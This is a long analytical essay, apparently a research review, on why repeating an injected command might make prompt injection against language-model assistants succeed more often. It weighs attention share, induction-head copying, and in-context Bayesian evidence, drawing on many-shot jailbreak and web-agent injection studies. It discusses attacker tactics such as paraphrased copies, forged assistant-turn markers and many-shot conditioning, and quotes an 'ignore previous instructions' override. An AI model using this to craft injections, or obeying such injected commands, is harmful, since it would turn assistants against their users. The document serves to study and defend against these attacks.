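| 2 | 7.4 | 7 of 32 (22%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| 5 | 148 | 8 of 32 (25%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 15 of 32 (47%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |

Extra attention made some failed injections succeed. General disruption is unlikely to explain this, because an injection succeeded only if the model took the particular action the attacker wanted. Attention equivalent to about seven copies turned roughly a fifth of the failures into successes. Raising it to the equivalent of 148 copies converted only one more, and just over half of the original failures still failed at the equivalent of 22,000.

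Real copies could have a larger effect than this imitation because they would draw attention in every layer, not just five. But the repetition would also be visible, and a model might treat it as suspicious, which could reduce the effect.

Chen and colleagues interpret their results as showing a threshold of attention below which the model refuses and above which it complies. They found that the model's confidence was high when it obeyed or refused, and low in the partial cases. A threshold could explain the mixed findings on copy counts, since extra copies would matter only for an injection that was already close to working. However, the partial cases should have been the closest, yet the smaller constants converted fewer of them than of the outright failures.

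### What a later copy can draw on

Repetition can also change what the model computes from the words, regardless of how much attention they get, because the causal mask lets every word in a later copy attend to the whole of an earlier one. If the hidden line in the boot review reads "send the reader to this shop", the word "send" can attend to "this shop" only from the second copy onwards, because in the first copy those words come after it.

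This route predicts a different effect from extra copies than the attention formula does, because the second copy gives every word access to the complete sentence and a third adds no new wording. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) reports that further copies kept improving models trained on repeated input when the task was to label individual words, whereas earlier research had found no gain beyond the first repeat in tasks that concern a whole passage. Following a command is probably closer to a whole-passage task.

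The prompt-repetition experiment of Leviathan and colleagues supports this route but provides almost no evidence about attention share. Repeating the entire prompt multiplies *A* and *B* by the same number, so each part's share stays the same under the formula. Something else must explain the gains in accuracy. Some of their multiple-choice tests put the answer options before the question, so the model first processed the options without access to the question. Repetition helped more in those tests than in the ones that put the question first, as expected from the causal mask.

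Three copies of the prompt worked about as well as two on most tasks, but often much better on two tasks that involved finding a name in a long list. The benefit of repetition nearly disappeared when models reasoned step by step, which matters for injections because many assistants now reason before they act. If a model restates an injected command while reasoning, it creates its own later copy, so the attacker's duplicate may add little.

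*PARTREP* tested repeating only the words a model finds hardest to predict. The method kept most of the gain from repeating the whole prompt while storing 59% as much text in memory, which implies that it repeated only about a fifth of the prompt. Much of the effect may therefore come from better processing of a few informative words.

Repeating part of a prompt can have no effect. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating the question neither improved nor reduced performance on three question-answering datasets. When a question comes after its source passage, its tokens can already attend to the whole passage, so the causal mask gives little reason to expect a gain from repeating the question.

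A repeated injection resembles the repeated question more than the repeated prompt. The user's request often comes before the page, so the model can already use it when processing the first copy. When processing the second copy, the model can also use the end of the first copy and any text between the two. This adds little information for a short command such as the one about the shop. Repetition might help more with a long, complicated instruction whose opening depends on its ending.

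### Repeating a trusted instruction

The closest case to repeated injection for which there is good data is a developer repeating an instruction. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (Lavrenko, 2026) tested seven models on 300 medical multiple-choice questions. The instruction told the models to respond under eight headings and not to choose an answer before the third. It appeared in the system message, before the question, after the question, or in any combination of these places.

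The proportion of responses that passed all eight automatic checks rose from 90.22% with one copy to 93.17% with two, but only to 93.24% with three. The second copy therefore removed about 30% of the failures. If the log-odds of compliance rose in proportion to ln *n*, a third copy would have raised the pass rate to about 94.5%. The difference is small, but it suggests that the benefit stopped growing sooner than attention share alone would predict.

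Where the extra copy went mattered at least as much as the number of copies:

| Place of the instruction | Passed all checks |
|---|---|
| System message | 88.81% |
| Before the question | 92.57% |
| After the question | 89.29% |
| System message and before | 91.52% |
| Before and after | 93.48% |
| System message and after | 94.52% |
| All three | 93.24% |

Adding a copy after the question helped most, though a copy there did poorly on its own. Two copies in the wrong places did slightly worse than one in front of the question. Neither the number of copies nor a simple advantage for text near the end can explain these results. A copy after the question can draw on both the question and the earlier instruction, which fits the causal-mask route, but the experiment did not test this directly.

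The gains were also modest in practice. Accuracy was 60.21% with either one or two copies. The instruction forbade choosing an answer too early, but the rate at which models did so rose from 1.52% with one copy to 2.30% with two and 3.12% with three. Repeating an instruction can evidently make a model worse at following part of it. A human judge also did a blinded check of 30 pairs in which the automatic tests had favoured the response to two copies. The judge agreed in 10 and saw no difference in the other 20.

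Both Lavrenko and Leviathan's team repeated trusted text. Developers train models to follow instructions in the system and user roles, and models already followed Lavrenko's instruction about 90% of the time with a single copy. A command on a web page has no such authority and usually fails. We can't tell from these experiments whether an extra copy would help more there, because compliance has more room to rise, or less, because the model has learned to disregard commands from that source.

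### Attention is not the same as influence

The main objection to the attention view is that a large attention weight needn't mean a large effect. A head's output is a weighted sum:

output = Σⱼ *wⱼvⱼ*

Here *wⱼ* is the weight on token *j* and *vⱼ*, called its value, is the information the head takes from it. A token with a high weight can still contribute almost nothing if its value is small or irrelevant to the decision. Later layers can also cancel what a head adds.

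In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) injected topics by directly editing models' internal numbers, without adding text to the prompt. Ou recorded the internal state a model forms when it is about to write a haiku on one topic, such as quarks, then added that state while the same model processed a request for a haiku on another, such as a cellphone. In the four models whose haikus were clear enough to score, 99% of the poems were about the added topic.

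The edited 7-billion-parameter model attended to the word for the requested topic two to three times as much as usual. Blocking that attention made no difference, and the model still wrote about the added topic every time. The same block caused an unedited model to lose the requested topic every time, while blocking a comparable amount of attention to random other tokens did not.

Ou found the same split in individual heads. When a model completes a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone, some heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. After an edit that introduced "Alice", these heads still attended to "Mary" at 100–120% of their usual strength, but wrote "Alice". According to Ou, the edit had changed the information stored at the positions the heads were reading, and the heads copied it as usual. The attention weights alone would have suggested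 that the heads were copying "Mary".

Ou's experiment shows that attention weights alone are poor evidence of what influenced an output. It doesn't show what happens during a prompt injection, because a web page can't edit a model as Ou did. The finding weakens the case from Hung and colleagues, who measured weights, more than the case from Chen and colleagues, who changed the attention and observed what the model did. Ou's results from unedited models also support a limited version of the attention view, since blocking attention to the topic was decisive in those models.

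Wang's experiment shows, without any tampering, that a block of copies can receive more attention while having less influence on the model's prediction. After the block, the prompt began a new clause that invited the model to name the repeated word. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the word's average probability peaked at 12.5% with five copies and fell to 6.2% with thirty, while the block's share of attention kept growing. Probability fell from its peak in all 13 models in the study, with the average decline per word ranging from 14% to 73%. When the prediction came immediately after the block, the probability instead rose and levelled off in the three models Wang tested.

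The declining curve is more worrying for an attacker, because a hidden command normally has to take effect at the start of the model's answer, some distance from where it appears. But naming a repeated noun is a very different task from obeying a repeated command.

A mathematical result suggests that even unlimited attention might not be enough to sway a model. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) considered a prompt with a question, a statement repeated *N* times, and a short closing cue. They proved that as *N* grows without limit, the model's next-token probabilities settle at fixed values, which depend on the question and the model. Once the copies hold nearly all of a head's attention, its output is a weighted average of what the copies contain, and one more identical copy barely changes it.

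Enough copies will make the model settle on the repeated answer if that answer is the most probable one at that limit, but otherwise no number of copies will. The proof assumes an infinitely long context window and rotary position embedding as the only source of position information, so it describes an idealised model. Still, it shows that an attention share approaching 100% doesn't guarantee that the model will eventually obey.

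Measurements of attacks give the attention view mixed support. Going from three copies to nine triples the odds of attention falling on the copies, so a head that gives 5% of its attention to one copy would give about 14% to three and 32% to nine. In the peer-review experiment by Zhu and colleagues, going from three copies to nine had no visible effect on GPT-5-mini's ratings. An advocate of the view could reply that the first few copies had already produced all the effect that attention could have. The fall in attack success in Laya is harder to reconcile with the view. If the copies drew more attention there, some other effect must have outweighed it, and if they didn't, as with ModernBERT-large, the basic arithmetic failed. Nobody appears to have measured attention and attack success together while varying the number of copies of an injected command, which would show whether extra copies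 fail to draw more attention or the added attention fails to make attacks more successful.

### What the view predicts

**Spacing.** The formula does not include the distance between copies, so eight copies in a block should draw as much attention as eight spread over a long document if their scores are equal. With rotary position embedding, however, the scores depend on distance. Hu and colleagues show that the score between two given tokens is a sum of waves in the distance between them, so it rises and falls as the distance grows. Scattered copies cover a wider range of distances, and one of them may land where the score is high. If scattered copies did much better than a block even after accounting for scores, a more likely explanation than extra attention would be that the model had recognised the block as repetition.

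Attention scores go through an exponential, so a copy whose score is higher by 2 draws as much attention as 7.4 ordinary copies. One well-placed copy could therefore draw more attention than several poorly placed ones. The formula doesn't determine which position is best, because that depends on what the attention heads learned in training. The causal-mask route gives later copies an advantage because they can draw on more text. Lavrenko's results agree with this for a second copy, but Xiong and colleagues had their best results with hidden instructions at the top of a document.

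If an attention head gives high scores to commands in general, five differently worded demands should draw about as much attention as five identical ones. A paraphrase can also draw on the version before it, just as a verbatim copy can, so exact wording has no special advantage under the attention view. Explanations based on induction heads differ because those heads match earlier occurrences of the same token and should respond more strongly to verbatim copies.

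## The view that copying circuits carry the instruction

When a passage appears twice in a model's input, induction heads help the model predict it the second time, so they might explain why repeating a command would help an attacker. But induction heads copy words, and most attackers want the model to carry out the command rather than repeat it.

### How the circuit works

Suppose the input so far is "open this link open this" and the model has to predict the next token. Two attention heads in different layers do the work. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, adds to each token's list of numbers a record of the token before it:

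| Position | Token | Record added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | none |
| 2 | this | comes after "open" |
| 3 | link | comes after "this" |
| 4 | open | comes after "link" |
| 5 | this | comes after "open" |

The induction head, in a later layer, works from the last token, "this", and gives its highest score to any position recorded as coming after "this", which here is position 3. It copies the word there, making "link" more probable as the next token. It needs the record because nothing else at position 3 shows which word came before it.

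Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first described the circuit in 2021, in a two-layer model made only of attention heads. The induction heads kept working on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow each other is no help. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then studied 34 transformers during training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Induction heads formed early, in the same short period when the models abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor the ability until the researchers changed the design to give the single layer information about the previous token. In small models made only of attention heads, disabling the induction heads removed almost all the benefit of earlier text. For their largest models, the researchers had only correlational evidence.

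They also found that copying can mislead a model. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models that had just formed induction heads became better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that the copying mechanism is more complex in larger models. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined it in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They gave the model a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, then a second sentence that broke off at "Aunt", which the model continued with "Sally". Some attention heads had marked the first "Sally" as an aunt's name, and others matched the second "Aunt" to names marked this way. When the researchers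 removed this information from the matching step, the model predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

To get this result, they had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to a token, later heads compensate. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many interventions.

Induction heads can also match words that aren't identical. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *HeadVis* that induction heads in the early layers of the same model often match identical tokens, while some in the middle layers match words by sound, by meaning or across languages. In a poem, one such head, at "gleam", attended to the line break after the rhyming word "dream" and copied it, as a literal induction head would after an exact match.

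### What a second copy adds

If the hidden line appears only once in the boot review, a literal induction head has little to match, because those words have probably not occurred in that order before. In a second copy, every token has appeared before, and the token that followed it the first time is usually the right prediction. If the two copies are adjacent, the head also predicts that a third will follow the second.

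A match of one word has only a small effect. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, then repeated one word from the middle and measured the probability of the word that had followed it in the list. If the probability were spread evenly over the list, each word would get 0.2%. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the probability was 4.3% with one induction head disabled and 1.4% with 100 disabled. In Qwen, it fell from 0.4% to 0.02%. Disabling 100 random heads raised the probability in seven of the eight models, so general damage did not cause the fall.

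Longer matches make a model much more confident. Mahaut and Franzon (2025, *Repetitions are not all alike*) had Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, continue 16,000 sentence openings by always choosing the most probable token. In 82% of cases, it ended up repeating the same words in a loop. The researchers then gave it just the looping phrase, twice in a row. The model continued the loop every time, and its confidence was low at first but much higher after the second cycle.

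Mahaut and Franzon also estimated which next token each attention head favoured. Two heads favoured continuing the loop in both set-ups, most strongly once the text contained two identical sequences. But when the loop began from the duplicated phrase, some heads favoured breaking it, and these grew stronger and more numerous with each cycle. Extra copies may therefore increase both support for copying and resistance to it. The researchers didn't disable any of these heads, so it isn't clear how much either group affects the loop.

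Neurons, as well as attention heads, are involved in repetition. They are the individual units in the step of each layer that reworks every token's list separately. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) found a small number that became more active as a loop went on. Switching them off reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. When the researchers forced these neurons on in the middle of an ordinary text, one model finished its sentence and then began copying earlier text. However, forcing random neurons on also caused many loops, and in two of the three models compared, the layers with the most repetition neurons did not closely match those containing induction heads.

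Copying circuits may not be the only cause of loops. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks that waste a model's computing time, describes a theory of "induction head toxicity", in which these heads dominate the output over other heads. It also describes another kind of loop, in which attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. Some researchers instead attribute loops to repetition in the training text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) treats the dispute as unresolved, partly because experiments that vary the training data require training new models, and so cover only a few.

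Repetition loops are hard to leave once they start. *LoopGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to break them, calls them self-reinforcing and cites work in which specially designed prompts reliably caused them. Larger models may be less prone to them. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025), turning up internal features linked to repetition affected GPT-2 small more than Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B, though all three are small by current standards.

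### When the answer begins

A model in a loop is writing the repeated text itself, so each new token has an earlier match. With a repeated injection, the copies are already in the input. The model still predicts the next token after every word of each copy, but the software ignores these predictions because the next word is already there. It uses only the predictions from the start of the answer onward. By then the latest token is usually a marker that opens the assistant's reply, and this marker doesn't match any word in the injected text. A literal induction head then has no match to continue from, however many copies the page contains.

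This fits Wang's finding that a noun repeated many times became less probable when a new clause followed the repetitions, but not when the model made its prediction immediately after them.

An attacker could create a match by forging part of a conversation and placing the words they want the model to write after a fake marker for the assistant's turn. If the application let the fake marker through, the real one would match it. Khan and P's forged replies don't test this, because Laya doesn't write an answer.

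Copying could also begin later in the answer. If a summary of the boot review quotes the first few words of the hidden line, each following word has four earlier matches, and the model may reproduce the rest. That would be enough for an attacker who only wants a slogan or a link to appear.

If copying circuits carry the instruction, repetition should help most when the attacker wants particular words in the answer. The evidence for this is mixed. More copies seemed to help Xiong and colleagues get a slogan or a political view into the answer, but they made almost no difference in *TracLLM*, where the injection asked for a particular wrong answer.

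### Copying compared with recall

Besides literal matching, a model may have a more general tendency to copy, taking its answer from the input instead of from what it learned in training. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) tested how easily they could strengthen or weaken this tendency in three models with 1 or 2 billion parameters.

The researchers began with thousands of facts, such as "Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica", and wrote two kinds of sentence for each. One kind stated a wrong answer, such as that the ridge is in the Americas. The other mentioned the Americas in an unrelated remark about heirloom seeds. They averaged the model's internal states over each kind of sentence and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting list of numbers represents the difference between a context that the model should ignore and one that seems to answer the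 question. Adding a multiple of this list to the model's internal state pushes the model towards answering from memory, and subtracting a multiple pushes it towards answering from the context.

The researchers then applied these pushes to new questions that the models could answer from memory:

| | Making the model copy | Restoring recall |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Vague mention of a wrong answer | Direct statement of a wrong answer |
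| Size of push | 3 | 30 |
| Where it worked | The wrong answer, the question's subject or the last token | The wrong answer only |
| Most effective layers | Middle to late | Early to middle |
| Effect on fluency | Small | Large |

Restoring recall took a push ten times as strong and worked in only one place. According to Farahani and colleagues, a push at the last token came too late because the model had already accepted the context. A successful push sharply reduced attention to the wrong answer and increased attention to the question's subject.

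"Easier" here refers to the size of the push, the choice of positions and the loss of fluency, not to the success rate. On one set of questions, the best intervention restored the right answer in Gemma2-2B 66% of the time, while the best push towards copying produced the wrong answer only 34% of the time.

The prompt may also have made copying easier, because it told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there. Both effects were much weaker in the 1-billion-parameter model, and the researchers tested nothing larger than 2 billion parameters. They didn't repeat any of the sentences. If extra copies of an injection slightly increase a model's reliance on the context, they could lead a model to use it when it was already close to doing so, but this is a guess. The experiment also tested which fact a model reports, not whether it follows a command.

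### From copying a command to obeying it

An assistant sends a file by writing a tool request that names an email function, the file and the recipient's address. Most of that request need not resemble an injected sentence such as "send the file", and copying the sentence does not send anything. An assistant could quote the injection word for word while warning the user about it, and the attack would have failed.

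Once a model starts to obey an injected instruction, it has to copy details such as the attacker's address exactly, and induction heads are well suited to that. So an attack may depend on these heads even if they don't affect whether the model obeys.

A function vector, a pattern of internal activity that represents a task, is more likely to carry the command itself. Suppose a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and then gives a new country. Certain attention heads, called function-vector heads, produce an output that represents the task of naming the capital, whichever country comes last. If researchers average this output over many prompts and add it to the model's internal state during a prompt with no useful examples, the model will often still name the capital.

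Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt gave ten examples of a task and one new case, and the researchers disabled up to 20% of the heads. Both kinds of head seemed to matter, function-vector heads more so, but some heads scored highly on both measures, so the researchers also disabled induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large loss.

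This seems to conflict with Olsson and colleagues' findings because the two teams measured different abilities. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Induction heads seem to help a model continue a text, while function-vector heads seem to help it work out and perform a task.

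Induction heads and function-vector heads may still be related. In the models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. The researchers suggest that copying may help a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

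In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) found a much larger role for induction heads. They showed Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled strings of letters, some with a pattern, such as XHXH, and some without. Disabling one induction head hardly affected how well the model recognised a new patterned string, but disabling three or more of its 1,024 heads reduced its recall, the share of patterned strings it labelled correctly, by about 75%.

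This result may not apply to commands. The damaged model sometimes produced broken output, so part of the loss may have come from general disruption. Doan and colleagues also chose the heads by how strongly they matched repeated text, without excluding any that might carry function vectors. Recognising that XHXH repeats is also unusually close to what induction heads do anyway.

Yin and Steinhardt's function vectors came from worked examples, while an injection is usually a written instruction. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Adding these vectors to prompts with no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The vectors worked much better in models trained further after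 pretraining, as we would expect if that training teaches models to follow instructions.

The models mostly used different heads for instructions and examples. Of the 20 most important heads for each, only 7 were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. The heads that Yin and Steinhardt knocked out may therefore not be the ones that carry an injected command. An attack that uses many worked examples may also work through different heads from one that repeats an order.

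One control in Davidson and colleagues' study suggests how repetition could help without any copying of words. In some models and tests, adding the same function vector twice worked about as well as adding one from examples and one from instructions, so a stronger signal for the same task can improve performance. But repeating an instruction wouldn't necessarily double the signal, because the second copy would add little in heads that already give the instruction most of their attention. The study used trusted instructions for simple tasks, so it isn't known whether an instruction on a web page produces a similar vector.

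### Knockouts and paraphrases

Nobody appears to have disabled induction heads while a model processed a repeated injection. Chen and colleagues blocked attention to injected text in groups of layers, but did not distinguish between types of attention head.

If induction heads explain why repetition helps, disabling them should remove most of the advantage that four copies have over one, while a single copy should work about as well as before. If function-vector heads carry the command, disabling them should weaken the attack at any number of copies. The experiment would need to disable random heads for comparison and spare heads that do both jobs, as Yin and Steinhardt did. It should also record attempts to obey separately from complete successes, so that a model that tried to send the file but got the address wrong isn't counted as refusing. A negative result from disabling only a few heads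 would be weak evidence, because others might compensate, as they seemed to in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Paraphrases can test this view without access to the model's internals. "Send the reader to this shop" and "direct visitors to our store" give the same instruction but share only the word "to". A literal induction head would have almost nothing to match, so the view predicts that rewording the copies should remove most of the benefit of repetition.

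That prediction is less certain if models also copy meanings. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate sets of heads for copying tokens and for copying whole words or names as concepts. Disabling the concept heads made models worse at translating and producing synonyms, but not at copying word for word. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy. Llama-3-8B, given a short piece of code, wrote a different version that did the same thing. Results were similar for a third model but less clear for a fourth, Pythia-6.9B.

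A rewording, or even a translation, could therefore act as a second copy for the concept heads. Paraphrases would then lose much less of the effect, except where the attacker needs an exact string, such as a random-looking web address or password. Such strings are much like the meaningless token sequences in Feucht and colleagues' experiments, where disabling the token-copying heads left models unable to copy them.

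## The view that repeated text counts as evidence

Language models learn from many kinds of text, including manuals, arguments, code and chat logs, and to predict the next word well they have to work out which kind the input is. A page that tells an AI to recommend a shop might be the start of a text in which an AI recommends it. If each copy of the command makes that continuation more probable, repetition would help an attacker by changing what the model does as well as which words it copies.

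### In-context learning as inference

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples or statements in its input, without any change to its weights. If a prompt gives several English words with their French translations and then another English word, the model will usually translate it. One theory describes this as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. During training, the model learns many patterns that a text can follow. The input makes some of these patterns more probable, and the model predicts the next word accordingly.

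Suppose that only two patterns are possible for the boot review. In pattern *c*, the assistant does what the hidden line asks, and in pattern *c′*, it writes an honest summary. For an input *x*, Bayes' rule gives

log [*p*(*c*|*x*) / *p*(*c′*|*x*)] = log [*p*(*c*) / *p*(*c′*)] + log [*p*(*x*|*c*) / *p*(*x*|*c′*)]

The prior odds, *p*(*c*) / *p*(*c′*), measure how probable obedience was before the line appeared. The likelihood ratio, *p*(*x*|*c*) / *p*(*x*|*c′*), measures how much more often such a line would occur in texts where the assistant obeys than in texts where it doesn't. The theory describes how the model's output probabilities change, so it doesn't require the model to hold beliefs in any human sense.

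### What eight copies are worth

If the prior odds of obeying are 1:19, a 5% chance, and each copy of the instruction has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, one copy raises the odds to 1.5:19, or about 7%. If the model treats eight copies as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 eight times, which gives 25.6:19, or about 57%. If it treats all eight as coming from one source, only one counts, and the chance stays at about 7%.

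The last column below shows how an attention share would grow from the same starting point:

| Copies | Counted as independent | Counted as one source | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| 4 | 21% | 7% | 24% |
| 8 | 57% | 7% | 39% |
| 16 | 97% | 7% | 56% |

Only the shapes of the columns are comparable, because an attention share isn't a probability of obeying. Across *n* copies, the log-odds of the attention share grow by only ln *n*, while independent evidence adds a constant 0.41 per copy. The evidence grows more slowly at first but overtakes the attention share at the fifth copy.

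Copies can also be partly dependent, like reviews by friends who have compared notes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for this case. If the errors in *k* reports follow a normal distribution with equal variance, and each pair has correlation *ρ*, the reports are worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.5, eight reports are worth 1.8, and no number of reports is worth more than two. Applied roughly to the example above, this would keep the chance of obeying below 11% however many copies the attacker added. Verbatim copies of one report have *ρ* = 1 and together are worth exactly one.

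The evidence view therefore predicts a large effect from repetition only if the model fails to treat the copies as one source.

### Many different examples

Much of the evidence that behaviour shifts in this way comes from jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues gave models a long made-up dialogue in which an assistant complied with many requests it should have refused, followed by a real request of the same kind. The attack did not work on Claude 2.0, then a leading model, with five examples, but it worked consistently with 256. On questions testing for malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on every model they tested, including GPT-4.

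They found that success followed a power law. If *P* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response after *n* examples, then on average

−log *P* = *Cn*⁻ᵅ + *K*

Here *C* sets how resistant the model is at the start, *α* sets how quickly examples reduce that resistance, and *K* is the limit below which −log *P* cannot fall, however many examples are added. If *K* is zero and *α* is 0.5, four times as many examples would halve −log *P*, raising a probability of 1% to 10%. Sixteen times as many would raise the same 1% to 32%. The law held for up to hundreds of examples. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens.

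Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher *α*, so they needed fewer examples. Safety training mostly raised *C* and left *α* about the same, even when the training data included the attack. With *α* = 0.5, an attacker would need four times as many examples if *C* doubled. This protects the model only while the context window is too short to hold them.

Bayes' rule suggests a reason for this. If safety training lowers the prior odds of bad behaviour but doesn't change the likelihood ratios, enough examples will always offset the reduction. If the prior odds in the boot example were ten times lower, at 1:190, the attacker would need only about six more copies, provided that the model counted each one as independent.

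Later results only partly support the power law. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found less regular curves in Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. When the prompt opened with an instruction designed to get around safety training, success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the limit of 128,000. These models all date from 2024, and the law may not hold in current ones.

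### Fitting a Bayesian curve

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the log-odds formula more directly. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 answers typical of a certain personality, such as a narcissist. They also steered the model by adding a list of numbers, representing that personality, to its internal state. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer in character is

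*b* + *am* + *γn*¹⁻ᵈ

where *b* is the prior log-odds, *m* is the strength of the steering, *n* is the number of examples, and *a*, *γ* and *d* are constants fitted to the data. If *d* were zero, every example would count equally. A positive *d* makes later examples count for less, which the researchers included because earlier work had found that evidence builds up more slowly than one example at a time.

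The formula predicts an S-shaped curve, in which the first examples change little, the next ones change a lot, and the last ones add almost nothing. It also predicts that steering will shift the whole curve left or right, as a change in the prior would. Llama's behavior matched both predictions. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples would bring the model to even odds, with a correlation of 0.97.

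The discount *d* can make a large difference. In the boot example, the model would reach even odds of obeying after about eight independent copies. With *d* = 0.5, it would take 53 copies, and eight copies would give a 14% chance of obeying instead of 57%.

A good fit doesn't show that the model is doing Bayesian inference. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a similar law and fitted it to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for an S-shaped curve with no Bayesian basis and 0.168 for a power law, and most of the differences between laws weren't statistically significant. The researchers say their results are compatible with Bayesian inference but don't prove it. Anil and colleagues also showed that two simplified versions of induction heads produce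 power laws, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether a model is treating repeated text as evidence or copying it.

Arora and colleagues' Bayesian law extrapolated better than the other laws. Using small models trained on artificial data, they fitted each law to the first 5% of the curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law had an error of 0.049, and the next best, the power law, had 0.062. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, the fit suggested that tuning had lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but that enough examples still overcame the lower prior. This matches what Anil and colleagues found with *C* and *α*.

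Arora and colleagues derive this law by assuming that all the examples are identical, which simplifies the mathematics of average behaviour. Each example still counts in full because it is a fresh draw from the same source. A repeated injection would work as evidence only if each copy were also a fresh draw, but eight copies of a line on a web page are more likely to come from a single decision by the page's owner.

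### Examples inside a web injection

All these experiments put the examples in the user's own prompt. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) put examples in injections instead. They tested AI agents on copies of six popular websites, where they placed injections in text such as an event's location or a user's post to get the agent to click a button or link. Each injection combined one of seven persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority, with one of five methods of manipulating a model. One of these methods, "many-shot conditioning", was to demonstrate a pattern for the agent to continue.

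Many-shot conditioning accounted for 226 of the 948 successful attacks, or 23.8%. This is a share of the successes, so it depends on how often the researchers used the method as well as on how well it worked. If half of the 3,780 runs had used it, a 23.8% share would have meant a success rate of only 12%, less than half the overall average. The design was balanced, however, so each of the five methods should have had 756 runs, and we can work out the rates:

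| Method | Successes | Share of successes | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 232 | 24.5% | 31% |
| Injected reasoning steps | 226 | 23.8% | 30% |
| Many-shot conditioning | 226 | 23.8% | 30% |
| Role-play or story | 154 | 16.2% | 20% |
| "Ignore previous instructions" | 110 | 11.6% | 15% |

Many-shot conditioning worked about twice as often as a plain command to ignore earlier instructions, which gives some support to the idea that demonstrations in untrusted text can sway a model. But the injections averaged only 787 characters, so they had room for only a few short examples. Korgul and colleagues also didn't vary the number of examples, so their results don't show whether a second or third one helped.

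### Varied examples against identical ones

Many-shot prompts show the assistant in the text complying with many different requests, which suggests that it complies with requests in general. A repeated injection contains one command many times. Even if a compliant reply followed each copy, the pattern could be explained just as well by a text that repeats itself.

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) distinguishes repetition from ordinary in-context learning by what the model has to predict. When a prompt repeats one question and answer, the model can get the next answer right by copying. In ordinary in-context learning, the questions and answers change and only the format recurs, so copying the last answer usually fails and the model has to work out what the task is.

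Anil and colleagues found that the variety of examples mattered for jailbreaks. Examples from only one category of harmful request, discrimination, failed to jailbreak the model on requests about deception. Examples from all the categories except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. Most of the other categories they tested gave similar results.

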